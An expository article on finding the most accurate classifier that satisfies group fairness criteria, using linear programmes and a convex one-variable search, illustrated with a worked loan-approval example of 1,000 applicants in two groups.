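# Computing the Most Accurate Fair Classifier by Linear and Convex Optimisation

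## The problem and what must be known to solve it

Fair classification is a field of machine learning and statistics that studies yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or make a job offer, where the decision-maker has some duty to treat different groups alike. Researchers usually express that duty as a group fairness criterion, an equation requiring some statistic of the decisions, such as the fraction of applicants accepted, to be the same in every group. Meeting such a criterion generally reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on the population. Someone who knows the joint distribution of features, group membership and outcomes in that population can compute exactly which decision rule makes the fewest errors while meeting the criterion. The computation uses standard methods, either linear programming or the minimisation of a convex function of one variable.

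A lender has 1,000 loan applicants from two groups, A and D. Each applicant would either repay or default, and the lender cannot see which. Rejecting someone who would have repaid is an error, and so is accepting someone who defaults. The lender wants to make as few errors as possible while meeting a fairness criterion. An employer has the same problem when choosing among candidates without knowing who would do the job well.

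### Features, groups, outcomes and scores

Write X for an applicant's features (income, credit history and so on), Z for the group, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. People with Y = 1 are the positives and people with Y = 0 the negatives. The joint distribution of X, Z and Y gives, for every combination of the three, the fraction of the population that has it. The group share p_A = P(Z = A) is the fraction of the population that belongs to A, and p_D is the same for D. The score is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the lender can see:

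η(x, z) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z).

A score here is a fact about the population, unlike a credit score, which is a company's estimate. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the people with those features in that group would repay, but the lender cannot tell from the score which ones.

A decision rule f accepts each kind of person (x, z) with probability f(x, z). The rule is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1, and randomised otherwise. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) use this setup in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, treating deterministic rules as a special case of randomised ones. Their rules are group-aware, meaning that f may depend on z, whereas a group-blind rule uses only x.

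The only information a group-aware rule needs from the features is the score. Suppose 200 people in group A have score 0.9. Half have long credit histories and modest incomes, the other half have short histories and high incomes, and 90 people in each half would repay. If the lender accepts one half and rejects the other, the expected numbers of accepted repayers and defaulters are the same as if it tossed a coin for each of the 200. All people in a group who share a score can therefore go into a single cell, which reduces the joint distribution to a short list of cell sizes and scores.

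Here is such a list for the lender's 1,000 applicants. Assume that the lender sees nothing that would separate people within a cell.

| Group | Score | People | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| A | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| A | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| D | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| D | 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| D | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Group A has 600 people and group D has 400, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. In group A, 340 people would repay (56.7%), and in group D, 170 would (42.5%).

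Treating this table as known is a strong assumption. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also take a joint distribution as given, but to adjust an existing yes-or-no prediction they need only the distribution of prediction, group and outcome. This consists of eight probabilities, which we can estimate accurately from a sample of reasonable size. Scores are harder to estimate. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* notes that the number of possible feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so a finite sample will probably miss many of them. A real lender has to estimate scores from data, and the exact optimum then serves as a benchmark.

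The same chapter points out that using a fixed joint distribution assumes the decision does not change the outcome. This assumption, which is easier to overlook, fails when, for example, a school predicts that a student will drop out and then steps in to help. The mathematics also cannot determine whether Y is worth predicting. If the recorded outcome reflects past injustice, a rule can satisfy a criterion defined by that outcome and still do no good.

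### The most accurate rule with no fairness criterion

The error rate of a rule is the fraction of people whom it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects, P(Ŷ ≠ Y), where Ŷ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Fix a cell with score η and let the lender accept each person in it with probability f. Accepting someone is an error with probability 1 − η, and rejecting someone is an error with probability η. The expected error per person is therefore

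f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η = η + f(1 − 2η).

This is a straight line in f. It slopes down if η is above 1/2 and up if η is below 1/2, so the best choice is f = 1 in the one case and f = 0 in the other. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reaches the rule by the same route, comparing the expected loss of the two decisions at each fixed value of the features. Averaged over the whole population, the formula becomes

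error rate = P(Y = 1) + E[f(X, Z)(1 − 2η(X, Z))],

where E stands for the average over the population. Every cell's acceptance probability sits in its own term, and nothing ties one cell to another. The lender can settle each cell separately and still end up with the best rule overall. A fairness criterion takes away exactly this convenience, because it links the cells of one group to those of the other.

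The result is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which accepts everyone whose score exceeds 1/2 and rejects everyone whose score is below it. This is a threshold rule, with the same cut-off for both groups, though the lender may still need to know a person's group to know their score.

Randomising cannot improve on this, since any f strictly between 0 and 1 gives an expected error that is a weighted average of the errors from accepting and from rejecting, which is never lower than the smaller of the two. For example, suppose a lender accepts a random 60% of the 200 people in group A's 0.6 cell, to match the share who would repay. On average, 48 of the 120 people accepted default and 48 of the 80 rejected would have repaid, for a total of 96 errors. Accepting all 200 makes 80 errors. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-,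 In-, and Post-processing*, state that all error-minimising rules agree except on people whose score is exactly 1/2, for whom any acceptance probability is optimal.

For the 1,000 applicants, the optimal rule accepts the cells with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 in group A and the cell with a score of 0.8 in group D. No cell has a score of 1/2, so no other rule does as well.

| Cell | Decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|
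| A, 0.9 | accept | 20 |
| A, 0.6 | accept | 80 |
| A, 0.2 | reject | 40 |
| D, 0.8 | accept | 20 |
| D, 0.4 | reject | 80 |
| D, 0.1 | reject | 10 |
| All | | 250 |

The error rate is 25.0%. We can check this figure without working out the rule. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, restate a known formula for the lowest possible error, which is the average over the population of the smaller of η and 1 − η. The smaller value is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three cells of A and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for those of D. Weighting these by cell size gives 0.25 again, so no lender with the same information can do better, whatever model it uses.

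The cut-off of 1/2 comes from counting both kinds of error equally, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Agarwal and Deshpande also allow a weight of α on wrongful acceptances and 1 − α on wrongful rejections, which moves the cut-off to α. A lender who used α = 0.7, because defaults cost more than missed business, would reject applicants in the 0.6 cell of group A. Their results hold for any α strictly between 0 and 1.

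### Four fairness criteria

The best rule accepts 400 of the 600 people in A (2/3) and 100 of the 400 in D (1/4). Whether this is unfair, and in what respect, depends on the fairness criterion.

**Demographic parity** holds if the selection rate, the fraction of a group that the lender accepts, is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = D).

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to the criterion because its formula leaves out the outcome Y. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages accepted match. Second, where repayment rates differ between groups, even a lender who accepted exactly the people who would repay would violate it. Such a lender would accept 56.7% of A and 42.5% of D.

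**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only the positives. It holds if the true positive rate, the fraction of a group's positives that the lender accepts, is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = D).

In lending, this criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. It does not restrict how the classifier treats people who would default.

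**Predictive equality** is the counterpart for the negatives. It holds if the false positive rate, the fraction of a group's negatives that the lender accepts, is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = D).

**Equalised odds** holds if both of the last two equations hold. A classifier that predicts every outcome correctly satisfies it, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in each group.

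Throughout the lending example, the positive outcome is that the applicant would repay. Some authors code default as positive instead, which swaps the meanings of the two rates. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion.

The most accurate rule fails all four criteria, and by wide margins:

| Under the most accurate rule | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 400/600 = 66.7% | 100/400 = 25.0% |
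| True positive rate | 300/340 = 88.2% | 80/170 = 47.1% |
| False positive rate | 100/260 = 38.5% | 20/230 = 8.7% |

More than half of the people in D who would repay get no loan, compared with about one in eight in A. The lender applied one cut-off to true probabilities, and the unintended gap arises because the scores are distributed differently around 1/2 in the two groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) explains that, in general, a single threshold on the score is optimal without constraints but usually violates group fairness criteria. The paper notes that a single threshold preserves demographic parity and equalised odds if the scores already satisfy them. There is no such exception for equal precision, where precision is the fraction of accepted people whose outcome is positive. In the example, precision is 75% in A and 80% in D, even though every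 score is exactly right.

Critics of equal error rates reply that when repayment rates differ between groups, an optimal rule will generally have different error rates too, so equalising them makes decisions in some group worse than necessary. *Classification* answers that comparing error rates shows who is harmed by the mistakes, which matters when the harm falls on a group that is already disadvantaged. The optimisation can measure how much accuracy is lost under each criterion, but it does not settle this dispute.

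Zeng and colleagues observe that perfect fairness may greatly reduce accuracy, so they allow a gap between the groups of up to some tolerance δ. With δ = 0.1, for instance, selection rates of 50% and 40% would pass.

Accepting everyone satisfies all four criteria and makes 490 errors. Rejecting everyone also satisfies them but makes 510. The best fair rule for this population must therefore make between 250 and 490 errors, whichever of the four criteria the lender adopts.

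### Linear programmes and convex functions

In a linear programme, one chooses numbers to minimise a weighted sum of them, with fixed weights, subject to constraints that other such sums equal a constant or stay on one side of it. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the example of a diet, where the unknowns are the quantities of various foods, the sum to minimise is their total cost, and the constraints require a minimum amount of each nutrient and no negative quantities. For the lender, the unknowns are the acceptance probabilities, one per cell, the sum to minimise is the number of errors, and each of the four criteria can be written as one or two linear equations.

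A convex function is one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. In symbols, for any x and y and any θ between 0 and 1,

g(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θg(x) + (1 − θ)g(y).

A straight line and a V are both convex. More generally, a chain of straight segments is convex if each segment has a higher slope than the one to its left. A problem is convex if the function to minimise is convex and the set of permitted points contains the line segment between any two of its members. Linear programmes meet both conditions.

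Convex problems are easy because they have no false local optima, which are points where no nearby point has a lower value but some point farther away does. Suppose x were such a point, and some permitted y had a lower value. Every point on the segment from x to y is also permitted. By the inequality above, the value at any of these points other than x is at most a weighted average of g(x) and g(y), which is less than g(x). Some of these points are arbitrarily close to x, which contradicts the assumption that no nearby point has a lower value. This argument fails without convexity. The function x³ − 3x has a local minimum at x = 1, where its value is −2, but its value at x = −3 is −18. Boyd and Vandenberghe therefore separate easy problems from hard ones by convexity, rather than by linearity as in the older view. In a convex problem, a lender searching for the best value of a single number,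 such as a selection rate common to both groups, can stop as soon as a small step in either direction fails to reduce the errors.

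## Writing the problem as a linear programme

The lender's 1,000 applicants fall into six cells, so a decision rule consists of six acceptance probabilities, each between 0 and 1. These are a₁, a₂ and a₃ for group A's cells, whose scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ for group D's cells, whose scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1.

One number per cell is enough, because a group-aware rule needs no information from the features beyond the score. Hardt and colleagues prove this for any weights on the two types of error and any fairness criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and outcomes.

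### The number of errors

Let cell i contain nᵢ people with score ηᵢ, and let fᵢ be its acceptance probability. Adding up the expected error per person, η + f(1 − 2η), over all the cells gives

errors = Σ nᵢηᵢ + Σ nᵢ(1 − 2ηᵢ)fᵢ.

The first sum is the number of positives, 510, which is also the number of errors the lender makes by rejecting everyone. It does not depend on the rule. In the second sum, the coefficient of fᵢ is the change in errors when the lender accepts the whole cell instead of rejecting it. Accepting group A's top cell, for example, gives loans to 180 people who would repay and 20 who would default, so its coefficient is 20 − 180 = −160. For the whole population,

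errors = 510 − 160a₁ − 40a₂ + 120a₃ − 60d₁ + 40d₂ + 80d₃.

Setting a₁, a₂ and d₁ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives 250 errors, the minimum without a fairness criterion. Dividing by 1,000 gives the error rate and replaces the size of each cell with its mass, the fraction of the population in it.

### The fairness constraints

A group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all weighted sums of its cells' acceptance probabilities. Each cell's weight is its share of the people the rate is computed over. Let mᵢ be the fraction of the group in cell i, ηᵢ the fraction of that cell that is positive, and π the fraction of the group that is positive. The weight of cell i is mᵢ for the selection rate, which covers the whole group; mᵢηᵢ/π for the true positive rate, which covers only positives; and mᵢ(1 − ηᵢ)/(1 − π) for the false positive rate, which covers only negatives.

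| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Coefficient of fᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rate | mᵢ |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | mᵢηᵢ/π |
| Predictive equality | false positive rate | mᵢ(1 − ηᵢ)/(1 − π) |
| Equalised odds | both of the last two | both of the last two, in separate equations |

For the lender's applicants, the coefficients are as follows.

| Cell | Errors | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
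|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.9 | −160 | 1/3 | 180/340 | 20/260 |
| A, 0.6 | −40 | 1/3 | 120/340 | 80/260 |
| A, 0.2 | +120 | 1/3 | 40/340 | 160/260 |
| D, 0.8 | −60 | 1/4 | 80/170 | 20/230 |
| D, 0.4 | +40 | 1/2 | 80/170 | 120/230 |
| D, 0.1 | +80 | 1/4 | 10/170 | 90/230 |

In each of the last three columns, the entries for a group add up to 1, because accepting the whole group makes every rate 1. This is a quick check on the arithmetic.

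The full linear programme for demographic parity is to choose six numbers that

minimise 510 − 160a₁ − 40a₂ + 120a₃ − 60d₁ + 40d₂ + 80d₃

subject to (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/3 = (d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃)/4,

with each number between 0 and 1.

For equal opportunity, the objective and the limits of 0 and 1 stay the same, and the equation becomes, after multiplying both sides by 17,

9a₁ + 6a₂ + 2a₃ = 8d₁ + 8d₂ + d₃.

For predictive equality it becomes

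(a₁ + 4a₂ + 8a₃)/13 = (2d₁ + 12d₂ + 9d₃)/23.

Equalised odds imposes both of these equations at once. All four programmes have solutions, since rejecting everyone satisfies every equation.

Other criteria fit the same form. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) consider eleven rates that researchers have proposed to equalise across groups. Seven are linear in the acceptance probabilities, including each group's overall accuracy. The other four, including precision, are ratios whose denominators depend on the number of people accepted, so equalising them does not give a linear equation.

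Hardt and colleagues use an early version of the programme with only four unknowns. They start from an existing yes-or-no prediction and choose the probability of acceptance for each combination of prediction and group, which amounts to the same programme with coarser cells. Suppose the lender had kept only the decisions of its most accurate rule, not the scores. Group A would then have one cell of 400 people with score 0.75 and one of 200 with score 0.2, and group D would have one of 100 with score 0.8 and one of 300 with score 0.3. A lender who knows the fine cells can still use any rule for the coarse ones, so merging cells can never lower the minimum number of errors and may raise it.

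### What must be known, and where it enters

| Known quantity | Value in the example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each cell | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 in A; 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 in D | errors, true positive rate, false positive rate |
| Distribution of scores within each group | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 in A; 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 in D | errors and all three rates |
| Group shares | 0.6 and 0.4 | errors only |
| Fraction of positives in each group | 56.7% and 42.5% | true positive rate and false positive rate, as a divisor |

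The last quantity follows from the first two, because a group's fraction of positives is its average score. For group A this is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.567. Sharma and colleagues estimate it from a sample by averaging the scores within the group.

The demographic parity equation contains no scores, so a lender can check the criterion without knowing anybody's outcome. This matters because repayment can take years to observe, and lenders may observe it only for people who received a loan (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*). Selection rates are available as soon as the lender has made its decisions. Finding the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity still requires the scores, because they determine the errors.

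The group shares p_A and p_D affect the coefficients in the error rate but cancel out of those in the gap in selection rates. Zeng and colleagues write the gap as a sum over the whole population, in which each person in group A has weight 1/p_A and each person in group D has weight −1/p_D. A cell of group A makes up a fraction p_A·mᵢ of the population, so its coefficient in the gap is p_A·mᵢ/p_A = mᵢ. In the error rate, the same cell has the coefficient p_A·mᵢ(1 − 2ηᵢ).

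Suppose that group D grows from 400 people to 1,200 while the proportions within it stay the same. The demographic parity equation does not change, so the lender can choose from the same rules. The error coefficients of D's cells triple, to −180, +120 and +240. Now take a rule that accepts the highest-scoring half of each group, and raise both selection rates by one percentage point. In the original population, this accepts 6 more people from A's 0.6 cell, which prevents 1.2 errors, and 4 more from D's 0.4 cell, which adds 0.8, so total errors fall by 0.4. In the enlarged population, it accepts 12 more people from D's 0.4 cell, which adds 2.4 errors. Total errors then increase by 1.2, and the lender does better to lower both rates. The larger a group is, the more its own accuracy influences the best common selection rate.

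### Tolerances, unequal costs and more groups

A tolerance δ replaces each equation by two inequalities. With δ = 0.1, demographic parity becomes

−0.1 ≤ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/3 − (d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃)/4 ≤ 0.1,

and the problem is still a linear programme. For equalised odds, Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, apply one tolerance to both rates, so that the larger of the two gaps decides whether a rule passes. Their unknowns are the false positive rate and true positive rate of each group, which they restrict to the pairs that some rule can achieve. Under exact equality all groups share a single pair, and the search is over two numbers. With a tolerance each group has its own pair, which is why Cruz and Hardt need a linear programme.

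Some fairness tests compare rates by their ratio instead of their difference. Celis and colleagues require the lowest rate in any group to be at least τ times the highest. This constraint is also linear for selection rates, because "D's rate is at least 0.8 times A's" is an inequality between two weighted sums.

Unequal costs change only the objective. If a wrongful acceptance costs α and a wrongful rejection costs 1 − α, the expected cost per person is (1 − α)η + f(α − η), so α − η takes the place of 1 − 2η. With α = 0.7, the lender minimises

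153 − 40a₁ + 20a₂ + 100a₃ − 10d₁ + 60d₂ + 60d₃.

The fairness equations are the same as before.

With K groups, making one rate exactly equal across groups takes K − 1 equations, each setting one group's rate equal to that of the first. Equalised odds takes 2(K − 1). If the rates may instead differ by up to a tolerance δ, comparing every pair of groups takes 190 comparisons for 20 groups. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, need only 20, because they add one more unknown, q, and require each group's rate to lie within δ/2 of q. The two formulations are equivalent, since rates that are all within δ of one another fit in an interval of length δ, whose midpoint can serve as q. The number of groups can itself become a problem when a criterion must hold for every combination of, say, sex, ethnicity and age band, because the number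 of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

A classifier with more than two classes needs one probability per class in each cell, and these must add up to 1. Xian and Zhao set up their programme this way, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also maximises accuracy over such probabilities.

A linear programme can impose several fairness criteria at once, but the added equations may leave little choice of classifier. Suppose the lender wants both demographic parity and equalised odds. Let t be the common true positive rate and u the common false positive rate. The selection rate is 0.567t + 0.433u in group A and 0.425t + 0.575u in group D, and these are equal only if t = u. The lender must then accept people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment.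 The number of errors is 510(1 − t) + 490t = 510 − 20t, which is lowest, at 490, when the lender accepts everyone.

### Why fractional probabilities make the problem easier

Suppose two rules satisfy the fairness equations, and the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule to apply. The result is a third rule, whose acceptance probabilities are the averages of those of the other two. It also satisfies the equations, because they are linear, and its expected number of errors is the average of theirs. The permitted rules therefore form a convex set, and every local optimum is also a global optimum.

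If the probabilities are restricted to 0 and 1, the average of two different permitted rules is no longer permitted. For example, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are both permitted, but their average, which accepts each person with probability 1/2, is not. The permitted rules are now isolated points, so it is impossible to move from one to another in small steps. Six cells give 2⁶ = 64 deterministic rules, and 50 cells would give about 10¹⁵.

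To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender must choose a subset of the numbers 9, 6 and 2 for group A and a subset of 8, 8 and 1 for group D so that the two totals are equal. The only totals that both groups can reach are 0, 8, 9 and 17, and just six of the 64 rules satisfy the equation. One of them matches A's 9 with D's 8 + 1. It accepts D's cells with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 but rejects the one with a score of 0.4, only because this makes the totals equal.

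In general, this is as hard as Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose group D has two cells, containing 37% and 63% of its members. A deterministic rule can satisfy demographic parity without treating everyone alike only if some of A's cells make up exactly 37% of A. Subset Sum is NP-hard, meaning that a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for a large class of notoriously difficult problems. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) finds the same jump in difficulty in the related problem of sorting people fairly into risk categories. If everyone with the same features must go into the same category, deciding whether a non-trivial fair assignment exists becomes as hard as Subset Sum.

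Laufer and colleagues study a question from American discrimination law, where a plaintiff can win by producing an alternative rule that serves the business equally well with a smaller gap between groups. They prove that searching for such a rule is NP-hard in general. However, they argue that this is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice, because a firm can often find a rule with a smaller gap even when it cannot feasibly find the one with the smallest gap.

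### How many cells need a random decision

A cell is fractional if its acceptance probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Allowing fractional cells makes the problem easy to solve, and some optimal rule has no more of them than there are equations linking the groups. For two groups, that means at most one fractional cell in the whole population under demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality, and at most two under equalised odds.

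A rule with a₁ = 0.6, d₁ = 0.8 and all other probabilities 0 shows why. It selects 20% of each group and makes 366 errors. It has two fractional cells but must satisfy only one equation, so both probabilities can change together without breaking demographic parity. Raising a₁ by 0.15 and d₁ by 0.2 adds five percentage points to both selection rates and reduces the errors to 330. Since d₁ is now 1, only one fractional cell remains, with a₁ = 0.75.

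The same argument works in general. Suppose an optimal rule has k fractional cells and must satisfy r equations, with k greater than r. A change to the k probabilities keeps all r equations true if it satisfies r linear equations in k unknowns, each with zero on the right-hand side. Because there are more unknowns than equations, some nonzero change does this. The k probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the lender can move them a little in the direction of this change or in the opposite direction. The number of errors changes at a constant rate along this line. That rate must be zero, because otherwise one of the two directions would reduce the errors of a rule that is already optimal. The lender can therefore keep moving, with no loss of accuracy, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, which removes a fractional cell. Repeating this step leaves at most r fractional cells.

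The bound also holds for two groups with a positive tolerance. The gap in each rate cannot be at its upper and lower limits at once, so each rate contributes at most one equation. If no gap is at either limit, some optimal rule has no fractional cells.

Agarwal and Deshpande give a looser bound. They note that a rule accepting the highest-scoring people in each group up to a common selection rate needs at most one fractional cell per group, or two in all. An arbitrary selection rate can require two, as the 20% rule shows. The tighter bound of one depends on choosing the best rate. For equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues use up to two cut-offs in each group and decide at random for everyone whose score lies between them, which can make many cells fractional. There is an equally accurate rule with at most two fractional cells, though both may be in the same group.

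The word "some" in the bound is necessary because a linear programme can have several optimal solutions. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) gives an example for the four-variable programme of Hardt and colleagues. If exactly half the population is positive, adding the same small amount to all four acceptance probabilities adds as many wrongful acceptances as it removes wrongful rejections. Both groups' rates rise by that amount, so equalised odds still holds. An optimal rule with four fractional cells can therefore exist alongside one with two or fewer, and a lender who prefers to leave less to chance can choose the one with fewer without losing accuracy.

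## Solving for equal selection rates

Under demographic parity, the lender accepts the same fraction r of each group. Agarwal and Deshpande's method finds the most accurate such rule in two steps. It first finds the best rule for each fixed r, which requires only a sorted list, and then finds the best r by minimising a convex function of one variable. For the 1,000 applicants, this replaces a linear programme in six unknowns with a calculation short enough to do by hand.

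### The best rule for a fixed selection rate

The best way to accept a fraction r of a group is to accept its cells in order from the highest score to the lowest until the accepted people make up that fraction, choosing at random within the last cell if only part of it fits. With r = 1/2, the lender accepts 300 people in group A, namely the whole 0.9 cell and half of the 0.6 cell. In group D it accepts 200, namely the whole 0.8 cell and half of the 0.4 cell.

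An exchange argument shows why no other rule with the same r does as well. A rule that departs from the sorted order must, in some group, accept people with a score of l while rejecting people with a higher score h. Let the lender accept one more person from the higher cell and one fewer from the lower. The selection rate stays the same. Accepting the first person changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2h, and rejecting the second changes it by −(1 − 2l), so the total change is

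(1 − 2h) − (1 − 2l) = −2(h − l),

which is negative. A lender who accepted A's 0.6 cell and rejected its 0.9 cell, for example, would save 0.6 errors with each exchange. Exchanging all 200 people would cut the errors in group A from 300 to 180.

These exchanges are between people in the same group. At r = 1/2, the lender could also avoid 0.4 errors by accepting one more person from A's 0.6 cell and one fewer from D's 0.4 cell, but the selection rates would then differ. Demographic parity lowers accuracy because it rules out such exchanges between groups.

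Agarwal and Deshpande prove the same point by comparing averages. For a fixed r, accepting the highest scorers in each group gives the accepted people the highest possible average score and the rejected people the lowest, which minimises both kinds of error. They call this rule a mass-threshold classifier because its cut-off is a fraction of the group instead of a score. They show in Theorem 1 that, for some r, a rule of this form is the most accurate of all rules that satisfy demographic parity, including randomised ones, so the lender only has to choose r.

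### How the errors change with the rate

Call the score of the next person the lender would accept in a group the group's marginal score, and write it s_A for group A and s_D for group D. At r = 1/2 these are 0.6 and 0.4. Now raise r by an amount k small enough that neither group reaches the end of a cell. The lender accepts extra people from A who make up a fraction p_A·k of the population, and extra people from D who make up p_D·k. The error rate changes by

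p_A·k(1 − 2s_A) + p_D·k(1 − 2s_D) = k(1 − 2S), where S = p_A·s_A + p_D·s_D.

S is the average of the two marginal scores, weighted by group share, and equals the fraction of newly accepted people who would repay. As long as S is above 1/2, most of them would repay, so raising r reduces errors. The unconstrained lender applies the same test to each cell, but the constrained lender must accept or reject people at the same rank in the two groups together.

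The slope 1 − 2S determines the shape of the error rate as a function of r. Between the points where a cell ends, neither marginal score changes, so the graph is a straight line. The graph has no jumps, because a small change in r affects only a small fraction of people. Where a cell ends, that group's marginal score falls, which lowers S and raises the slope. The graph therefore consists of straight segments with increasing slopes, which makes it convex. This is Agarwal and Deshpande's Theorem 2, though *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) had already proved a matching result for a lender's expected utility. Agarwal and Deshpande define S as the score of a composite cell containing a slice of each group, so the group shares are implicit in their formula.

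On a straight segment, the lowest value is always at one of the ends. The lender therefore only has to consider r = 0, r = 1 and the rates at which a cell ends in either group, which we can call the breaks. The full method is:

1. Sort each group's cells by score, highest first.
2. Add up the cell sizes down each list to find the breaks.
3. Start at r = 0. If S is above 1/2 on the way to the next break, move r to that break and repeat. Otherwise stop.
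4. Accept the top fraction r of each group.

Each move in step 3 passes the end of at least one cell, so n cells require at most n moves, each with one comparison and a small update to S. These moves take time proportional to n, while the sorting before them takes time proportional to n log n and is the slowest part when n is large. Agarwal and Deshpande suggest evaluating the error rate at every break, but by convexity the lender can stop at the first break after which S is at most 1/2.

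The breaks depend only on the distribution of scores within each group, so a lender can reuse the same list when solving the problem again with different group shares or costs. Since S never rises as r increases, the lender can search the list by repeated halving, which takes about 20 evaluations of S for a million breaks. The method also works for more than two groups, with S as the weighted average over all of them.

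### The solution for the 1,000 applicants

Group A's cells end at r = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and group D's at r = 1/4, 3/4 and 1. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the first value of S is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. The calculation fits in one table and starts from the 510 errors the lender makes by rejecting everyone.

| Common rate r | s_A | s_D | S | Change in errors per percentage point of r | Errors at the end of the interval |
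|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 | −7.2 | 330.0 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | −4.0 | 296.7 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.4 | 283.3 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | +4.4 | 320.0 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | +6.8 | 490.0 |

S falls below 1/2 at r = 2/3, so 2/3 is the best common selection rate. At this rate, the lender makes 283.3 errors per 1,000 applicants on average, an error rate of 28.33%. Without the criterion it makes 250, so demographic parity adds 33.3 errors.

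In group A, the lender accepts everyone in the cells with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, as it did without the criterion. In group D, it must accept two thirds of 400 people, or 266.7 on average. Of these, 100 come from the 0.8 cell and the other 166.7 from the 0.4 cell, so the lender accepts 5/6 of the 0.4 cell and rejects the rest at random. Some would find this hard to defend, because the lender can see no difference between the people it rejects and those it accepts from the same cell.

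| Cell | Fraction accepted | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.9 | 1 | 20.0 |
| A, 0.6 | 1 | 80.0 |
| A, 0.2 | 0 | 40.0 |
| D, 0.8 | 1 | 20.0 |
| D, 0.4 | 5/6 | 113.3 |
| D, 0.1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| All | | 283.3 |

All of the lost accuracy is in group D. Of the 166.7 additional people who get loans there, 66.7 repay and 100 default. D's true positive rate rises from 47.1% to 86.3%, close to A's 88.2%. Its false positive rate rises from 8.7% to 52.2%, well above A's 38.5%.

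Only one cell needs a random decision, because A's 0.6 cell ends exactly at r = 2/3. This agrees with the bound of one fractional cell for a single fairness equation, which *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* (Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) also establishes.

Unequal costs change only the cut-off for S. With a weight of α on wrongful acceptances, the slope becomes α − S, and the lender raises r as long as S is above α. With α = 0.7, S equals the cut-off for all r between 1/4 and 1/3, so every rate in this range is optimal, with an expected cost of 113.

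### The same answer from averaged scores

The condition S = 1/2 also follows from research on predicting numbers fairly. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) consider an employer who predicts salaries and wants the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. The employer finds a candidate's rank within their own group, then looks up the market salary of the person at the same rank in the other group. The prediction that meets the requirement with the smallest mean squared error is the average of that salary and the candidate's own market salary, weighted by group share. Two candidates at the same rank in different groups therefore receive the same prediction.

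Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) prove in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that this also solves the yes-or-no problem. Averaging scores in the same way and accepting everyone whose averaged score is at least 1/2 gives the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity. The averaged score at rank r is S, so their rule accepts the same people as Agarwal and Deshpande's.

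Their theorem assumes that scores vary continuously, so that no two people tie. People in the same cell do tie, but the lender can break the ties by ordering them at random within the cell. Chzhen and colleagues similarly add a very small random number to each prediction. D's 0.4 cell then occupies ranks 1/4 to 3/4. One sixth of its members get an averaged score of 0.70, two thirds get 0.52 and the last sixth get 0.28. The lender accepts everyone with an averaged score of at least 1/2, which is the first 5/6 of the cell, as before.

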